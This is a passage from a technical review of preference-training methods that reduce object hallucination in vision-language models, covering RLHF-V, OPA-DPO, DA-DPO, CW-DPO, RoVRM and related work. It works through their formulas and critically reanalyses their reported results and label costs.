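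These results show that much of a large public pool is unnecessary, but the comparison doesn't include random subsets. Since a random quarter of the smaller pool was enough for Qwen2-VL-7B, a random 0.9 million examples might also have come close to 99%. A single training run on a random 15% would test this.

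## RLHF-V: 1,400 answers corrected by people

In 2023, a team from Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore tried a new kind of label rather than selecting among existing ones. For *RLHF-V*, annotators rewrote the false parts of a single answer instead of ranking two answers, the usual method. The resulting model learned from only 1,400 corrections but hallucinated less than LLaVA-RLHF, which had learned from 10,000 rankings. This experiment introduced the claim that better-designed feedback can replace more feedback, which several later projects took up.

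### What a ranking mixes together

The team describes the difference $Y$ between a preferred answer and a worse one as a sum of three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

The true preference $Y_p$ is what the judge cares about, for example whether the clock in the picture shows the time the answer gives. The shallow bias $Y_s$ covers features that happen to accompany preferred answers but don't affect their quality, such as a favorite phrase. The wording noise $Y_n$ comes from the many ways to say the same thing. The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, and nobody measures the three parts separately.

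A model trained on ranked pairs learns from every difference between the two answers. Copying a shallow feature is often the easiest way to lower the loss, so bias in the pairs can teach the model the wrong behavior. Noise does not push the model in any particular direction, but averaging it out takes more pairs.

Rankings also force annotators to choose between answers that contain different errors. Suppose one answer gets the color of a dog right and the number of chairs wrong, and another does the reverse. Whichever answer the annotator picks, the label rewards an error and doesn't specify how many chairs there are.

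A corrected answer differs from the original only in the rewritten segments, so bias and noise can enter only there. For example, if annotators often delete mentions of objects that aren't in the image, the corrected answers will tend to be shorter than the originals, and the model may learn to say less.

Researchers had labeled segments of answers before *RLHF-V*. The survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) describes M-HalDetect, a dataset that labels each segment as accurate, inaccurate or analytical. Such labels show where a model went wrong, and the corrections in *RLHF-V* also supply the right text.

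### Dense DPO

Plain DPO gives every token of an answer the same weight. The team's variant, dense direct preference optimization (DDPO), gives more weight to the tokens that the annotator changed. It scores an answer as

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in U} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i \in C} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma\,|C|$$

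Here $U$ and $C$ are the sets of positions of the unchanged and changed tokens, $|U|$ and $|C|$ are their sizes, and $\gamma = 5$. Dividing by $N$ keeps the length of an answer from determining its score. The loss is the earlier DPO loss with $s_\theta(x,y) - s_{\text{ref}}(x,y)$ in place of the log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$.

Suppose a model describes a picture of a cat as "A brown dog sleeps on the sofa", and the annotator changes "dog" to "cat". If each word is one token, six tokens are unchanged and one is changed, so $N = 6 + 5 = 11$. The changed word has a weight of 5/11, or 45%, compared with 1/7, or 14%, in an ordinary average.

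Suppose that training doubles the probability of "cat" in the corrected sentence, halves that of "dog" in the original and leaves the other words alone. The weighted log-ratios are $5 \times 0.693 / 11 = 0.315$ and $-0.315$, a gap of 0.63. With the team's $\beta$ of 0.5, the loss falls from 0.693 to $-\log \sigma(0.315) = 0.548$. With $\gamma = 1$, the same change would lower the loss only to 0.645.

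But most of the focus on errors comes from the data and would be there without the new loss's extra weight, because plain DPO already concentrates on the changed words when the rest of the pair is the same. The words "A brown" have the same context in both sentences, so their contributions cancel exactly. The words "sleeps on the sofa" follow "cat" in one sentence and "dog" in the other, so their contributions cancel only approximately.

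### Training and results

The starting model, Muffin, combines the image encoder BEiT-3 with the 13-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. Its developers had trained it on 180 million image-text pairs and 1.1 million instruction examples. The RLHF-V team first fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about photographs with answers written by people. They also turned off random cropping of the training images, because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions and so teach the model to describe objects that aren't in the image.

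The 1,400 prompts came from existing instruction data and from GPT-4, which generated requests for image descriptions. Muffin generated the answers that the annotators corrected. About 41% of the corrections were about objects, 20% positions, 17% numbers and 10% attributes such as color. Training for seven passes over the data took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

For the main test, MHumanEval, people checked each model's answers to 146 prompts, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench. The share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6% for Muffin to 21.9% for RLHF-V, and the share with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The 34.8% drop in hallucination rate given in the paper's abstract is the relative reduction for objects only. The relative reduction for all kinds of hallucination is 26%.

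The improvement was larger on Object HalBench, where the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, scored 13.6%. Of all object mentions, 7.5% were false for RLHF-V and 7.3% for GPT-4V. However, GPT-4V gave much more information, naming 2.1 times as many objects per answer.

None of these tests measures coverage, so it is unclear how much true detail Muffin's answers lost through training on the corrections. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers against a reference, the score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3, and the score for complex reasoning fell from 97.7 to 91.6. The conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, and GPT-4's rating of how informative the answers to MMHal-Bench were also rose. The model may have become somewhat more cautious in long descriptions, but these results don't suggest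 that it simply stopped giving information.

### How much came from the 1,400 corrections

The team also trained versions of the model without some of the components. The table gives the percentage of the 146 answers that contained each kind of hallucination. The last column gives the number of answers with any hallucination, calculated from the percentages.

| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind | Answers |
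|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 | 109 |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 | 95 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 | 84 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with dense DPO (RLHF-V) | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 | 81 |
| RLHF-V, then 1,200 descriptions by GPT-4V | 45.2 | 10.3 | 20.6 | 75.3 | 110 |

Tuning on VQAv2 removed hallucinations from 14 answers, and the 1,400 corrections removed them from another 14. Half of the improvement therefore came from VQAv2's labels, which aren't counted in the 1,400. There were many of these labels; one part of VQAv2's test set alone has 107,000 questions.

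The two sources of labels fixed different errors. VQAv2 helped mainly with numbers, and not with objects or positions. The corrections reduced false objects from 34.3% to 21.9%, so the reduction reported in the paper's abstract seems to come from them. But every version trained on the corrections had first been tuned on VQAv2, and the original Muffin might have learned less from the corrections.

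The new loss, dense DPO, contributed little. It had three fewer answers with hallucinations than plain DPO, but each rate is based on 146 answers and has a standard error of about four points. Dense DPO did better on positions and worse on numbers, and the two losses tied on objects. This is roughly what one would expect if the shared words in each pair mostly cancel.

The last row of the table is better evidence that the design of the labels matters. The team had GPT-4V write 1,200 long image descriptions and trained RLHF-V to imitate them. The model then named 1.8 times as many objects, and its hallucination rate rose to 75.3%, slightly above that of the original Muffin. A similar number of labels from a stronger model had undone the whole improvement. The team argues that GPT-4V describes details the smaller model cannot make out, so imitating it teaches the smaller model to invent them.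 Corrections avoid this problem because they stay close to the level of detail in the model's own answers.

### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 rankings

To compare corrections with rankings directly, RLHF-V replaced its own data with 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's human rankings on hallucination. A model trained on only 200 corrections, one eleventh as many examples, had about the same hallucination rate on MHumanEval as the model trained on the rankings.

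However, the comparison changes both the type of feedback and the model that wrote the answers. The annotators corrected answers written mostly or entirely by Muffin, the model being trained. LLaVA-RLHF's rankings compared answers that its developers had sampled from their own model, which makes different mistakes. Some of the advantage may therefore come from feedback on Muffin's own errors. Rankings of Muffin's answers would have separated the two effects, but the team did not collect any.

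Corrections also take more work. According to *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, the 10,000 rankings cost $3,000, or $0.30 each. At that price 2,200 rankings cost $660, so 200 corrections would be cheaper only if each cost less than $3.30. In *RLAIF-V*, a follow-up from the same group, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paid annotators about $10 an hour to work on detailed image descriptions. At that wage, $3.30 pays for about 20 minutes, and correcting a 64-word answer probably takes less time than that. The corrections were therefore likely cheaper, but not eleven times cheaper.

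The broader comparison with LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 rankings is harder to interpret because the finished models differ in nearly every way. Before any preference training, LLaVA-RLHF had learned from 122,000 examples adapted from human-labeled datasets, including 83,000 yes-or-no questions from VQAv2. Both projects therefore relied on far more human labels than their headline numbers include, and some of those labels were the same.

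### Objects guessed from the scene

A model that recognizes a street may mention a person who isn't there because streets usually have people in them. RLHF-V tests for this kind of guessing in living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets. For each scene, it takes the ten objects that appear most often and measures how often a model falsely mentions them, first across all test images and then only in images of that scene. A large increase suggests that the model mentions objects because they are common in that scene.

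RLHF-V's rate rose by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 5.0 for GPT-4V, and the team concluded that RLHF-V was more robust. The table averages the published rates over the four scenes. Its last column, which is not in the paper, gives the rise as a percentage of the rate on all images.

| Model | All images (%) | Images of the scene (%) | Rise in points | Relative rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
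| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 9.2 | 42 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 18.3 | 23.5 | 5.2 | 28 |
| Qwen-VL | 21.3 | 26.2 | 5.0 | 23 |
| RLHF-V | 3.9 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 43 |
| GPT-4V | 5.7 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 88 |

RLHF-V has the lowest rates in both settings, which matters most to a user. But typical scenes raised its rate proportionally as much as they raised LLaVA-1.5's, and LLaVA-1.5 had no preference training. The corrections may have made false objects rarer everywhere without reducing the model's tendency to guess from context. The comparison omits Muffin, so it cannot show how the corrections changed that tendency.

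RLHF-V's advantage over GPT-4V also depends on the scene. GPT-4V's rate rose by 11.2 points in living rooms and 7.5 in bathrooms. In kitchens and streets it rose by only 1.1 and 0.4 points, less than RLHF-V's 2.1 and 2.3. GPT-4V also names about twice as many objects, which gives it more chances to name a false one.

### What later projects kept

The dataset remained in use longer than the model. According to the project's code repository, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback*, the dataset had grown to about 5,700 corrections by January 2024, which explains the larger figure in some surveys. The additions cover answers from other models and new kinds of images, such as paintings, landmarks and photographs of text. The developers of MiniCPM-V 2.0, a small open model, trained it on the data, and Chen and colleagues included the dataset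 in the pool of data for their reward model.

*CHiP* (2025), which proposes another variant of DPO, reports training on 5,000 samples from the RLHF-V dataset. One of its two starting models is the Muffin checkpoint that the RLHF-V team had already tuned on VQAv2, so the resulting model was also trained on VQAv2 labels.

The corrections work less well on models that did not write the original answers. When the RLHF-V team applied its data and method to LLaVA, the hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin. Yu and colleagues later used the dataset to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had written none of the answers in it. The share of descriptions with a false object on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% without preference training to 28.5%. It fell to 10.1% when they kept the same prompts but trained on pairs of LLaVA-1.5's own answers, judged by another open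 model.

Yu and colleagues also tried pairs with LLaVA-1.5's own answers as the rejected ones and the human corrections as the chosen ones. The result was 25.7%, hardly better than with the original dataset. They suspect that the model learned shallow patterns from these pairs, which fits the reasoning in *RLHF-V*. A correction removes differences in style only if the rejected answer is the text that the annotator corrected. Their own method also aims to remove such differences, but by sampling both answers from the same model, and it returns to plain DPO. Adding the human corrections to the machine-judged pairs still reduced hallucinations further.

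Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, keep the extra weight on errors. But they argue that DPO learns little from corrected answers because these are off-policy, meaning the model would rarely produce them itself.

Feedback on parts of an answer has turned out to matter more in reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded whether each of 160 kinds of object was present in 5,000 photographs. A Qwen model produced the 800,000 labels, and people checked samples of them. When the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these labels with GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage, the average number of facts in its detailed descriptions fell from 41.6 to 31.7. When the team instead rewarded each short segment of an answer for the objects it named, coverage on AMBER rose from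 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of false mentions stayed almost the same, at 4.8% compared with 4.9%. Answers sampled for GRPO can differ in every sentence, so there is no shared text to cancel out, and the reward has to indicate which part was wrong.

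## OPA-DPO: 4,800 answers corrected by another model

Yang and colleagues, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research Asia, believe that a model learns little from DPO on corrections like RLHF-V's because, before training, it would almost never give the corrected answers. Their method, on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), therefore fine-tunes the model on the corrected answers before DPO. GPT-4V makes the corrections instead of human annotators, and the training set has 4,800 examples.

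### Three ways to build a hallucination pair

Earlier methods differ in where they get the two answers of a preference pair. POVID and HALVA use injection, which takes a correct answer as the chosen one and adds errors to it to make the rejected one. For example, the rejected answer might mention a toaster in a kitchen that has none. The model being trained might never make that mistake, and training may leave its own habitual mistakes uncorrected. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) describes a variant in which the model adds the errors itself.

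RLHF-V, HA-DPO and HSA-DPO use correction, in which the model writes an answer and people or a stronger model repair it. The rejected answer then contains the model's real mistakes, but the chosen one may contain details that the model would hardly ever produce. RLAIF-V uses self-generation, in which the model writes both answers and another model judges which has fewer errors. But both answers can share an error, so if a model always mistakes a violin for a guitar, no pair of its own answers will correct it.

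Among the earlier methods that Yang and colleagues compared on LLaVA-1.5-7B, RLAIF-V, which uses self-generated answers, did best. It lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 34.7% to 16.2%, while POVID, HALVA and HA-DPO left it between 32.2% and 35.6%. HSA-DPO's chosen answers are corrections of the kind that DPO supposedly cannot learn from, yet it reached 13.4% with 8,000 examples on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%.

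### Why DPO might ignore a correction

DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the probability the reference model gives an answer approaches zero while the trained model gives it some fixed probability, that answer's term grows without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that training can never teach the model such an answer.

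This holds only in the limit, because language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so the penalty is always finite. The penalty also grows slowly, with the logarithm of the reference probability, as that probability falls. In the exact solution given earlier, the best model multiplies an answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalizing, so a large enough reward can make up for a low reference probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer's reward is 2.3 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of $e^{23}$, or about ten billion.

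It is also unclear which answers count as improbable. Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if its reference probability exceeds a small threshold, but they don't give a value. Even if every token in a 64-token answer has a probability of 70%, the whole answer has a probability of only about one in eight billion. Averages per token are more informative, and the team uses them in its measurements.

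The second argument concerns the gradient. For one pair, let $g = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the gap between the two log-ratios. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta g)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap widens. Suppose training raises the chosen answer's log-probability from −100 to −50, while the rejected answer's doesn't change. The gap is now 50, and the factor has dropped to $\sigma(-5)$, or 0.007. The pair has almost stopped contributing to training, although the chosen answer's probability is still only $e^{-50}$. An answer that starts at −20 can gain at most 20, so its rise alone cannot push the factor below $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12.

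This is the better of the two arguments because it describes what happens during training rather than at an optimum that training may never reach. But the collapse probably takes many updates, not the single one that Yang and colleagues describe.

### What the measurements show

To test the diagnosis, Yang and colleagues took 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised and measured their average log-probability per token before and after training. DPO alone barely changed it, while fine-tuning followed by DPO clearly raised it.

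On the same answers, the average KL divergence per token between the trained 7B model and the original was 0.039 after DPO alone and 0.371 after the full method. Fine-tuning alone produced a divergence of 0.276, and the DPO step that followed moved the model only 0.025 from its new reference, the fine-tuned model. DPO changed the model little from either starting point, and fine-tuning caused most of the divergence. This may be partly because the initial learning rate for fine-tuning was 20 times that of the DPO step.

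Two later experiments vary the source of the answers more directly. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of its own answers, then replaced only the chosen answers with reference answers from the original datasets. The trained model mentioned a false object in 13.7% of its Object HalBench descriptions when the chosen answers were its own, and in 24.3% when they were reference answers.

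Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, varied which model wrote both answers in each preference pair. They averaged five hallucination scores from Object HalBench and AMBER, where lower is better. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of its own answers lowered its average from 25.2 to 3.7. Training it on pairs from one of three stronger models, including GPT-5 mini, lowered the average only to between 11.2 and 16.0.

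Outside answers also differ in length and style, so neither experiment isolates probability as the cause. The rule may also not hold at every point in training. For text-only language models, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that outside answers sometimes work better, depending on how far alignment has progressed.

### The four steps of OPA-DPO

OPA-DPO first samples LLaVA-1.5's answers to requests about images. GPT-4V then receives the image, the request, the sampled answer and a "ground truth" answer from an existing dataset. It grades each sentence of the sampled answer from 1 (entirely wrong) to 4 (accurate), labels the kind of error and rewrites as little as possible. In one published example, LLaVA-1.5 described a potted plant in a living room. GPT-4V changed the plant to a vase with flowers and added a sentence about a Christmas tree that LLaVA-1.5 had missed.

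The third step fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5 for two passes on both the ground-truth answers and the corrected ones, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The fourth step runs four passes of DPO, with the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model. The reference model could now plausibly give the chosen answers, and the rejected answer is the one LLaVA-1.5 originally wrote.

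OPA-DPO stays close to the original DPO recipe. Rafailov and colleagues had already advised fine-tuning on the chosen answers when they come from another source. OPA-DPO's contribution is to apply that advice to corrections and measure how much it matters.

### The image and anchor terms

Each example gives the DPO step two ordinary pairs: the ground truth against the original answer, and the correction against the original answer. The loss also has two terms adapted from mDPO. Let $x'$ be the same request with a copy of the image in which 30% of the pixels are masked. For each chosen answer $y_w$,

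$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x',y_w)]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

The total loss is the ordinary loss plus the anchor term plus 0.2 times the image term. The image term rewards the model for making a good answer more probable with the intact image than with the damaged one. Since the text is the same with both images, learning which wording judges like doesn't improve this term.

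The anchor term keeps the chosen answer from losing probability. In the earlier DPO example, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one gave the same loss as −1 and −6. But the anchor term is 0.598 in the first case and 0.744 in the second, where the chosen answer lost probability.

Both terms help prevent repetition, a failure that hallucination scores can miss. The 7B model got stuck repeating words or sentences in 15.7% of its AMBER descriptions without the image term and 6.7% without the anchor term, compared with 0.6% for the full method. Too strong an image term also causes repetition. Raising its weight from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the hallucination rate to 9.3%, the lowest in the paper, but the model got stuck in 20.8% of descriptions.

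OPA-DPO also weights sentences by GPT-4V's grades. The stated aim is to concentrate on errors, but the weights listed in the paper's appendix favor accurate sentences, giving them 2.5 and entirely wrong ones 1.0. A second set of weights, in the image term, does favor sentences with recognition errors. Removing both sets raised the hallucination rate only from 11.6% to 12.6%.

### Results on AMBER

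The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER's 1,004 photographs, all in percent. RLAIF-V is included for comparison.

| Training | Examples | Descriptions with a hallucination | False object mentions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.7 | 7.7 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuning step only | 4,800 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 52.8 |
| DPO only | 4,800 | 22.6 | 3.8 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO (OPA-DPO) | 4,800 | 11.6 | 2.2 | 47.9 |
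| DPO only | 2,400 | 26.8 | 4.6 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO (OPA-DPO) | 2,400 | 15.1 | 3.3 | 47.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2 | 3.0 | 50.4 |

OPA-DPO used less than a third as many examples as RLAIF-V, and its hallucination rate was 4.6 points lower. The additional reduction of 13.26% given in the paper's abstract is this difference divided by the untrained model's rate of 34.7%. On Object HalBench, 39 of OPA-DPO's 300 descriptions contained a false object, compared with 48 of RLAIF-V's, but this three-point difference could be due to chance. RLAIF-V did better on MMHal-Bench, with a hallucination rate of 38% compared with OPA-DPO's 45%.

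The results for the separate steps don't fully fit the diagnosis. DPO alone cut the hallucination rate by 12.1 points, although it barely changed the probability of the corrected answers. It probably worked by making the rejected answers, which contained the model's own mistakes, less likely. Fine-tuning alone cut the rate by 11.5 points, and the two together cut it by 23.1, almost exactly the sum. So for the 7B model, fine-tuning didn't make the DPO step remove more hallucinations than it did alone.

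The results for the 13-billion-parameter model support the diagnosis better. DPO cut the rate by only 4.3 points when applied to the original model, from 31.8% to 27.5%, but by 8.6 points when applied after fine-tuning, from 21.4% to 12.8%.

With 2,400 examples, OPA-DPO still had a slightly lower hallucination rate than RLAIF-V, but it made more false mentions and had lower coverage. Yang and colleagues report that with 600 examples its hallucination rate was still lower than those of most other methods, though they show this result only as a point on a graph. This is a modest achievement, because four of the six other methods they list for the 7B model had rates of 32% or more.

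Other teams' figures for OPA-DPO-7B on AMBER are close to the original. Yu, Xu and colleagues list a hallucination rate of 11.4%, with a lower coverage of 45.5%, and Nam and Jeong list a hallucination rate of 13.7%. The method also worked on LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model. According to Microsoft Research's blog post *OPA-DPO*, 2,400 examples lowered that model's hallucination rate by 43.2% in relative terms.

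### What the model stopped mentioning

OPA-DPO's lower hallucination rate came with a loss of detail, as coverage fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. In the table, the fine-tuning step alone slightly raised coverage, so DPO caused the loss. In one published example, the original 13B model wrongly said that each of three people in a field had a backpack. The trained model left out the backpacks, but also the trees that were in the image.

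On POPE's hardest questions, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%, while precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, rose from 89.1% to 95.6%. Half of the 3,000 questions concern objects that are present, so these figures imply that the model recognized about 68% of those objects, down from 80%. It wrongly answered "yes" to about 3% of the questions about absent objects, down from 10%. Nearly all of this change had occurred by the end of fine-tuning.

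Microsoft Research describes the resulting behavior as a conservative strategy that favors details the model can verify. That may be a good trade for a user who wants a short, reliable description, but it would be a poor one for someone asking whether a particular object is in the picture. GPT-4 graded the model's answers on LLaVA-Bench at 83.2 overall, almost the same as the original model's 83.0.

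### The labels behind the 4,800 examples

No person labeled anything for OPA-DPO, but the number of examples understates how much supervision it used. The "ground truth" answers are the preferred answers from 4,800 randomly chosen examples in RLAIF-V's dataset, so another model had already judged them before GPT-4V saw them. Each example has two chosen answers, so the fine-tuning step learned from 9,600 demonstrations. GPT-4V also supplied a grade and an error label for every sentence it checked.

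The comparison with RLAIF-V's 16,000 examples is less independent than it looks, because OPA-DPO reuses part of RLAIF-V's output and adds corrections from a stronger model, GPT-4V. The published experiments don't test the ground-truth answers and the corrections separately, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed. Yang and colleagues also warn that GPT-4V can itself hallucinate, and they mark invented details in their own example of its feedback.

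### Down-weighting easy pairs

If the source of an answer affects how much a model learns from a pair, some pairs in a dataset may be far more useful than others. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that DPO quickly learns pairs with an obvious difference and then keeps widening the gap on them, while it learns subtle pairs more slowly.

They estimate how easy a pair is in two ways. CLIP measures how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one does, and LLaVA-1.5 supplies the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. The team converts each difference to a value between 0 and 1, written $\hat c$ and $\hat m$, with high values for easy pairs. It then computes

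$$\hat\beta = 1 + \frac{a_c\,\hat c + a_m\,\hat m}{a_c + a_m}$$

where $a_c$ and $a_m$ are the accuracies with which CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 pick out the chosen answer. Training multiplies the usual $\beta$, here 0.2, by this number, which lies between 1 and 2.

A larger $\beta$ makes the loss level off sooner. At the start of training, the easiest pair has twice the influence of the hardest one. Their influence becomes equal when the gap $g$ in both pairs reaches about 4.4, and at a gap of 15 the hardest pair has almost ten times as much influence. The method therefore lets the model learn easy pairs and then stops it from overlearning them.

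The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from damaged images and injected errors. Plain DPO on this dataset reduced the AMBER hallucination rate only from 36.4% to 35.7%, and it reduced GQA accuracy from 62.0% to 45.3%. With the adjusted $\beta$, the hallucination rate was 28.0% and GQA accuracy was 59.8%. Removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs worked less well than adjusting $\beta$, with GQA accuracy between 53% and 56%.

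So the method mostly prevents damage to other abilities. Its coverage of 57.4% is much higher than OPA-DPO's, but its hallucination rate is still more than twice as high, even though OPA-DPO used a small fraction of the data.

Harder pairs are also not always more useful for training. Qiu and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5's scores to sort pairs by difficulty into four equal groups, then trained a separate model on each. The hardest group gave the worst AMBER hallucination rate, 35.4%, and the second easiest gave the best, 30.5%. They suspect that in many of the hardest pairs, the rejected answer is actually correct. Yu, Xu and colleagues give the most weight to pairs of medium difficulty, whose two answers the model currently ranks about equally. This lowered their Object HalBench hallucination rate from 13.7% to 12.3%.

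### Harder questions about several images

The question can also make a pair difficult. *S2H-DPO* (Shukla, Jandial and Ross, 2026) built pairs about sets of images at three levels, with 20,000 examples per level. At level 1, the request names the image to look at. Level 2 requires comparing several named images, for instance to decide whether two people are related or to add up shapes. At level 3, the model must find the right image on its own, as in "Caption the image containing a peacock". The rejected answer at level 3 is a caption that Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote for the same images without being told which object to look for.

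Training on all three levels raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on three multi-image tests from 43.7% to 49.0%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 2.5 points, and the small Qwen3-VL-2B gained 1.8. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on only the chosen answers gave 46.9%, so more than half of its improvement was possible without the rejected ones.

Teaching the levels in order of difficulty scored 45.6%, worse than mixing them, even though the method's name stands for "simple to hard". Level 2 alone gave 48.1%, slightly more than the 47.3% from level 3 alone, which had the hardest questions. On 500 new questions that asked which image contained a certain object, the trained model was right 31% of the time, up about seven points from before training. It had learned rather little about searching, since guessing among the three to five images would succeed about 26% of the time if the set sizes were equally common.

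### Rejected answers that the model would never give

OPA-DPO addresses chosen answers that are too improbable. In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues study the same problem in rejected answers. When a bad answer already has almost no probability, DPO can keep lowering it, and the probability it removes goes mainly to the outputs that were already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

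Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and training penalizes the third. A gradient step of size 1 on the underlying scores changes the probabilities to about 78%, 22% and 0.2%. The second word loses a quarter of its probability although nobody judged it to be wrong. Over many such steps, the model becomes overconfident and its wording becomes less varied.

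Their method, cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO), has two stages. The first fine-tunes the model on good captions and adds a mild penalty for bad ones. Zhang and colleagues say that this keeps bad captions from becoming too improbable. The formula they give is weaker: it pushes bad captions down to a threshold and then stops, but does nothing to hold them there. The second stage multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio in the DPO loss by

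$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ sets the level below which an answer counts as easy, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight changes. With a floor of −3 and $\tau = 0.5$, a rejected answer that averages −2 keeps 88% of its weight, and one that averages −5 keeps about 2%.

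On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, CW-DPO scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a model's captions match human-written ones for the same photograph. Plain DPO scored 136.9 and OPA-DPO 138.5. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, CW-DPO scored 74.6%, plain DPO 71.1% and OPA-DPO 73.1%. Plain DPO also raised the model's calibration error, the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.12 to 0.25, while CW-DPO kept it between 0.08 and 0.10.

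These experiments provide little evidence about small datasets or hallucination. The first stage alone used about 85,000 examples in the caption experiments, GPT-4o wrote the rejected captions by slightly altering good ones, and none of the main tests measures how often the model mentions objects that aren't in the image. The cooling weight made only a modest difference. With a fixed weight, the model still reached 141.5 on CIDEr and 73.6% on MMMU. Skipping the first stage lowered the scores further, to 137.6 and 71.8%. As with OPA-DPO, much of the gain came from fine-tuning the model before preference training.

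## RoVRM: text preferences used to train a reward model for images

RLHF-V and OPA-DPO reduced the number of image labels needed by making each one more informative. In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) tried to replace some image labels with preferences between text answers, which are far more plentiful. The largest open set of image preferences they knew of, RLAIF-V's, had about 83,000 pairs, while a single text dataset, UltraFeedback, had more than 340,000. The gap has since narrowed; Chen and colleagues, for example, pooled 414,000 image pairs.

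Wang and colleagues assume that people want much the same from an answer whether or not it concerns an image. A reward model could then learn general standards from text and learn from image pairs how to apply them. However, AI judges labelled both datasets, so the main experiment tests whether AI preferences transfer, rather than human ones.

### Training in three phases

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model or VLM and replace its output layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces a single number. Wang and colleagues started from LLaVA-1.5-7B. For a request $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimizes

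$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. If the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31. As with DPO, a model can lower this loss by learning from the wording alone.

In the first phase, RoVRM learns from text requests and answers alone. The second phase uses image preferences but replaces each image with a caption. People wrote the captions for images from the COCO collection, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the rest. For a photograph of mangosteens, the caption names the fruit, and the model learns to score an answer that mentions mangosteens above one that suggests pitaya. In the third phase, the model receives the images themselves.

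Training the reward model on the three kinds of data in sequence worked better than training it on all three at once. Wang and colleagues tested both versions in reinforcement learning on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With the version trained on all the data at once, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.5%, while the LLaVA-Bench score improved a little, from 66.7 to 68.0. With the version trained in sequence, the hallucination rate fell to 23.4% and the LLaVA-Bench score rose to 78.3.

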